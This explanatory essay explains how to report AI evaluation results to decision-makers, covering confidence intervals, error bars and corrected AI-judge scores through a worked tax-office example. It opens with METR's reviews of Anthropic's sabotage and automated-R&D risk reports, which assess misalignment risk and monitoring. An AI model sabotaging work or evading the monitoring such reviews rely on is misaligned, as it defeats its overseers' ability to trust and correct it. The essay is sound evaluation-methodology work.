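Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and a methodological improvement, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators more access under new terms, but those terms did not yet apply to this review.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement with Anthropic could affect which precautions the company should take.

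METR's earlier reviews also contained important reservations. In October, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

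### What "the outside evaluator agrees" leaves out

A board member who read only that the outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would probably assume that METR had verified the company's case. The board member might then approve a more capable model because it had the same safeguards, although METR's agreement rested mainly on the limits of the current models. A regulator might see no need to ask for the withheld examples or for better monitoring. Neither would know that the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's account.

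A short summary can avoid this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which gives both the conclusion and the doubt about its basis. The heading omits the role of limited capabilities, which a reader needs to know when the conclusion will be out of date. Two sentences in the style of ICD 203 would be enough: "METR's best guess is that the risk from these models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. The review relied on Anthropic's internal report, which METR considered far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

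## Writing the result for decision-makers

METR's reviewers stated both their conclusion and their doubts about its basis, so a summary could give each its own sentence. Many AI evaluations report a score but nothing about its uncertainty, which leaves a writer with less information to summarize.

### What published results usually include

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. AI judges did at least part of the grading in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human raters in 13.0%.

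Another team doing the survey might have reached a somewhat different figure from 16.0%. Two reviewers read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a measure similar to kappa. That average covers 30 questions, so it doesn't show how reliable the 16.0% is.

Missing statistical tests still appear to be a common problem. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists them among the flaws that audits often find in widely used benchmarks for AI agents, along with incomplete checks of the answers and leaked test data.

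Leading developers print error bars on some charts, but readers often can't tell what the bars mean. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives several examples. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus standard errors. Scale AI's leaderboard called its margins only a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed its error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. If Anthropic resampled only the repeated attempts at each problem, the bars would also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo found only one report with 95% intervals, METR's chart of how long a task AI agents can complete, and its bars were so faint that readers could easily miss them.

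### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff, and one of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

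The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft pays too little attention to non-technical readers, although insurers and regulators increasingly rely on evaluation results. NIST had invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists, so it knew that such people read these reports.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST have both proposed guidelines, which Arawjo summarises together as calling for confidence intervals and, when AI judges do the grading, "error mitigation". Arawjo complains that such calls often leave practitioners to choose the statistical methods.

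In July, government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, finished a joint guide called *Best Practice*. AISI announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide still refers readers to the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample and to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent. It mentions prediction-powered inference and agreement between judges as options.

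The guide explicitly does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could therefore check an AI judge against human grades, as the guide recommends, and then publish the judge's uncorrected pass rate with a narrow interval and the agreement figure beside it. The reader would have to work out how the pass rate and the agreement figure relate.

For research papers that combine human and AI grades, Arawjo provides a more specific checklist. The authors should report:

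- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- how they chose the items for human grading, and whether the choice was random
- how they built and tested the judge, and how they kept that data separate from the study's data
- who the human raters were, how they worked, how far they agreed and how the authors combined their grades
- how closely the judge's grades matched the human ones in each group, including the squared correlation that determines how much the judge adds
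- which correction they used, the corrected result and the effective number of human labels

Arawjo also wrote a model paragraph for the essay study. It gives the kappa, the effective number of labels and the corrected p-value but omits the estimated differences between topics and their intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the study might have missed. Arawjo generally prefers intervals to p-values but had not yet validated a method for intervals between separate groups.

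The checklist is designed for prediction-powered inference, so a pass rate corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead of the squared correlation. The checklist also omits a statement of what nobody has measured, which decision-makers need.

### How readers interpret error bars and ranges

The choice of error bar can change a decision. The corrected score of 40% in the earlier example has a standard error of 5.6 points. If a chart also shows a required minimum of 50%, a bar of one standard error on each side runs from 34% to 46%, well below the minimum, while the 95% interval runs from 29% to 51% and includes it. The shorter bar makes the system look certain to fail.

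Arawjo's post warns that people wrongly treat bars of one standard error as almost certain to contain the true value. Experienced researchers misread them too. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to move two averages on a chart until the difference was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals.

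It is safer to print the difference between two scores with its own interval, as in the comparison of two models on GPQA Diamond, than to rely on the common rule of thumb that scores differ if their bars don't overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the p-value is about 0.16 when bars of one standard error just touch, so the difference could easily be chance. When 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, which is far stricter than the usual 5% level.

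Error bars also encourage readers to treat every value inside them as possible and every value outside as impossible. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, tested gradient plots, which show the 95% interval as a solid block of colour that fades beyond its ends. According to Arawjo's post, people drew more accurate conclusions from these plots than from bar charts with error bars. Violin plots, which are wider where values are more likely, did equally well.

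Arawjo's software draws a different version, with four nested intervals in fading shades. For the 40% estimate, they would be:

| Interval | Range |
|---|---|
| 68% | 34% to 46% |
| 90% | 31% to 49% |
| 95% | 29% to 51% |
| 99% | 25% to 55% |

A 50% line would fall in the paler part of the plot, so a reader would see that the threshold is near the edge of what the data support. Arawjo did not test this version on users, and whether it would improve their decisions is still unknown.

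*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics including immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty given as a numerical range or in words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. Some organisations fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust, and these results are a good reason to write "29% to 51%" instead of "roughly 40%, though this is uncertain".

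Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found that reports of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects on audiences, while numerical error ranges had positive effects or none. If specialists really do disagree about what counts as a correct answer, readers should rely on the score less, so some loss of trust is appropriate. Printing only the interval may reassure readers, but it hides this reason for caution. Explaining why the specialists disagree, when the reason is known, helps readers decide how much the disagreement matters to them.

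### One result, reported in full

Suppose a tax office is testing an AI system that drafts replies to taxpayers. The system answers 1,000 questions chosen at random from last year's enquiries, and an AI judge passes 540 of the replies, or 54%. From an earlier test of the same system, the office has 100 replies that tax specialists graded correct and 100 that they graded wrong. The judge passed 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. As in the earlier worked example, applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to these numbers gives an estimate that 40% of the system's replies are correct.

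| | |
|---|---|
| **Result** | An estimated 40% of the draft replies are correct (95% interval 29% to 51%). The AI judge passed 54%, and the estimate corrects for its errors. |
| **What the interval covers** | Chance in which 1,000 questions the office drew, and chance in the judge's error rates, which come from only 200 replies. |
| **Who agreed with whom** | The judge and the specialists gave the same pass-or-fail grade to 160 of the 200 earlier replies. With the current mix of correct and wrong replies, they would be expected to agree on about 78%. |
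| **Evidence that the grades are correct** | One specialist checked each of the 200 earlier replies against the tax rules. Nobody has rechecked those grades. |
| **Not measured** | How often two specialists would agree, whether the judge's error rates have changed since the earlier test, and how much harm the wrong replies could do. |

The agreement line has two figures because half of the earlier replies were correct, compared with an estimated 40% of the current ones. Without this explanation, anyone who tried to reproduce the "78% agreement" from the 200 grades would be puzzled.

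Evidence that the grades are correct needs its own line because the judge and the specialists can agree and both be wrong, for example by misreading the same tax rule.

The interval also depends on its assumptions. If a developer's update has made the judge more lenient since the earlier test, the true accuracy could be below 29% even if the calculation is correct. The office can avoid this problem by having specialists grade a random sample of 200 current replies. With prediction-powered inference, those grades would also reduce the margin from 11 points to about 6.

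### The same result for three readers

A statistician who has to check the result needs the inputs:

> The judge passed 540 of 1,000 replies. In an earlier test, it passed 90 of 100 replies that specialists had graded correct (sensitivity 0.90) and failed 70 of 100 they had graded incorrect (specificity 0.70). The Rogan–Gladen estimate of accuracy, which corrects for these error rates, is 40%, with a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% interval of 29% to 51%. The interval assumes that the questions are independent, the specialists' grades are correct and the judge's error rates have not changed. Only one specialist graded each reply, so we could not measure agreement between specialists. The appendix gives the model versions, the judge's prompt and every grade.

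The statistician can reproduce the 40% and try other assumptions. If another team reports a score of 45% on different questions, the statistician can't conclude from these figures that its system is better, because the interval around 40% is too wide. The statistician also can't tell from the score which replies are correct. About 180 of the 540 replies that the judge passed are probably wrong.

The head of the tax office has to decide whether the system may send replies without human review, and needs much less detail:

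> About 40% of the draft replies are correct. The true figure could reasonably be as low as 29% or as high as 51%. An AI program graded the replies, and we have corrected for its tendency to accept wrong ones. This estimate depends on tax specialists' grades, which nobody has rechecked.

The executive can conclude that staff should review every reply. Even at 51%, nearly half of the replies would be wrong, so the width of the interval doesn't affect this decision. The result doesn't show that the system is useless, because staff may still save time by correcting drafts, which the test didn't measure. The summary leaves out the 78% because it wouldn't help the executive do anything beyond what the sentence about correction already allows.

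A regulator who requires at least 50% correct replies has a harder decision, because the threshold lies just inside the interval:

> The estimated accuracy is 40%, below the required 50%. The 95% interval, 29% to 51%, just includes 50%, so the test does not show that the system meets the requirement but cannot rule it out. The interval does not account for errors in the specialists' grades or for changes in the judge since the earlier test.

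Whether the regulator should approve the system depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the system meets the standard, the regulator should refuse approval, because the lower end of the interval is far below the 50% threshold. With this judge and the same calibration set, the estimate would have to be at least about 60% for the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

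If the system is already in use and the regulator must show that it falls short, the result is borderline. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval reaches 51%, above the 50% threshold, so it doesn't prove a violation. But a regulator who only wants to know whether accuracy is below 50% could use a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. That limit is about 49%, just under the threshold. The rule should specify the type of interval before anyone sees the results, so that neither side can choose the calculation that favours it. In a case this close, the regulator would do better to order the additional 200 gradings.

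The uncorrected result would have supported the opposite decision. A pass rate of 54% on 1,000 replies has an ordinary 95% interval of about 51% to 57%, which lies entirely above the threshold. A developer could have submitted that interval with the 78% agreement, and a regulator who read the agreement as evidence for the score would have approved a system that is probably wrong more often than right.

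An average may also be the wrong figure for a regulator. The International Network suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. A tax office could meet a 50% threshold while giving dangerous advice to one group, such as taxpayers facing a penalty deadline. The regulator should therefore ask for a separate count of harmful replies.

### Wordings to avoid

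Writers sometimes present agreement between judges as confidence in the score. For example, "We are 95% confident in the score because the judges agreed 95% of the time" equates two unrelated percentages.

Others are harder to spot because each word is defensible. "The judge was validated against experts" is true of the tax example but omits that the judge accepted 30 of 100 wrong replies.

| Instead of | Write |
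|---|---|
| "We are 95% confident because the judges agreed 95% of the time." | "The judges gave the same grade to 95% of the answers. The score is 70%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 79%. The interval does not cover mistakes that the judges share." |
| "The system's accuracy is 54%, plus or minus 3 points." | "The AI judge passed 54% of the replies. After correction for its errors, the estimated accuracy is 40% (95% interval 29% to 51%)." |
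| "The judge was validated against experts." | "The judge accepted 90 of 100 replies that specialists had graded correct and 30 of 100 that they had graded wrong." |
| "Accuracy was 40 ± 5.6." | "Accuracy was 40% (95% interval 29% to 51%)." |
| "Accuracy was not significantly below 50%, so the system meets the standard." | "The estimate is below 50%, but the test is too small to rule out an accuracy of 50%." |
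| "Experts confirmed the grades." | "One specialist graded each reply. Nobody measured how often two specialists would agree." |

The reasoning in the fifth sentence of the left column makes the standard easier to meet with a smaller test. If the office had tested only 20 replies, almost any result would have been "not significantly below 50%", so a developer could meet the standard by collecting as little data as possible.

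### Whether two figures are too many

A reasonable objection is that busy readers will confuse an interval with an agreement rate, however carefully the writer separates them. Even trained researchers misread error bars, and a second percentage gives readers another number to misread. Someone who sees "40%" and "78%" on the same line may well take the 78% as the probability that the 40% is right. A single rating, such as "medium confidence", avoids that mistake and is quick to use for readers sorting through hundreds of results.

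The cost of a single rating shows when someone has to act on it. Suppose an organisation rates confidence as high when agreement is high and the interval is narrow, and as medium when only one of these holds. Three of the invented examples from earlier would come out as follows:

| | Agreement | Score and margin | Rating | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 answers, two evaluators who always agree | 100% | 70% ± 14 | medium | more answers |
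| 4,000 answers, two careless evaluators | 82% | 58% ± 1.5 | medium | more careful grading |
| 4,000 answers, two evaluators who like fluent prose | 100% | 70% ± 1.4 | high | a check by independent specialists |

The first two results get the same rating but need different remedies. Paying for thousands more answers in the second case would narrow the interval further but would not improve the grades. The third result gets the best rating, although its score is ten points too high, because the rating does not include evidence that the grades are correct. Including that evidence would lower the third rating, but it would also make it even harder for readers to tell why a particular result was "medium".

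Most of the confusion between confidence in the score and agreement between evaluators comes from printing the two figures side by side, so a writer can prevent it by separating them. The headline needs only the estimate and its interval. The agreement figure belongs in a later sentence that names the evaluators and what they graded. It should preferably be a count, such as "160 of 200 replies", which is harder to mistake for a probability. The executive's version omits the agreement figure but keeps the warning about the unchecked grades.

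An organisation that must use a single confidence rating can include the reason for it, such as "low confidence, because one specialist graded each reply and nobody rechecked the grades". It can also show the summary to a few intended readers before publication and ask whether the interval allows for mistakes by the specialists. If they say yes, the wording needs revising.
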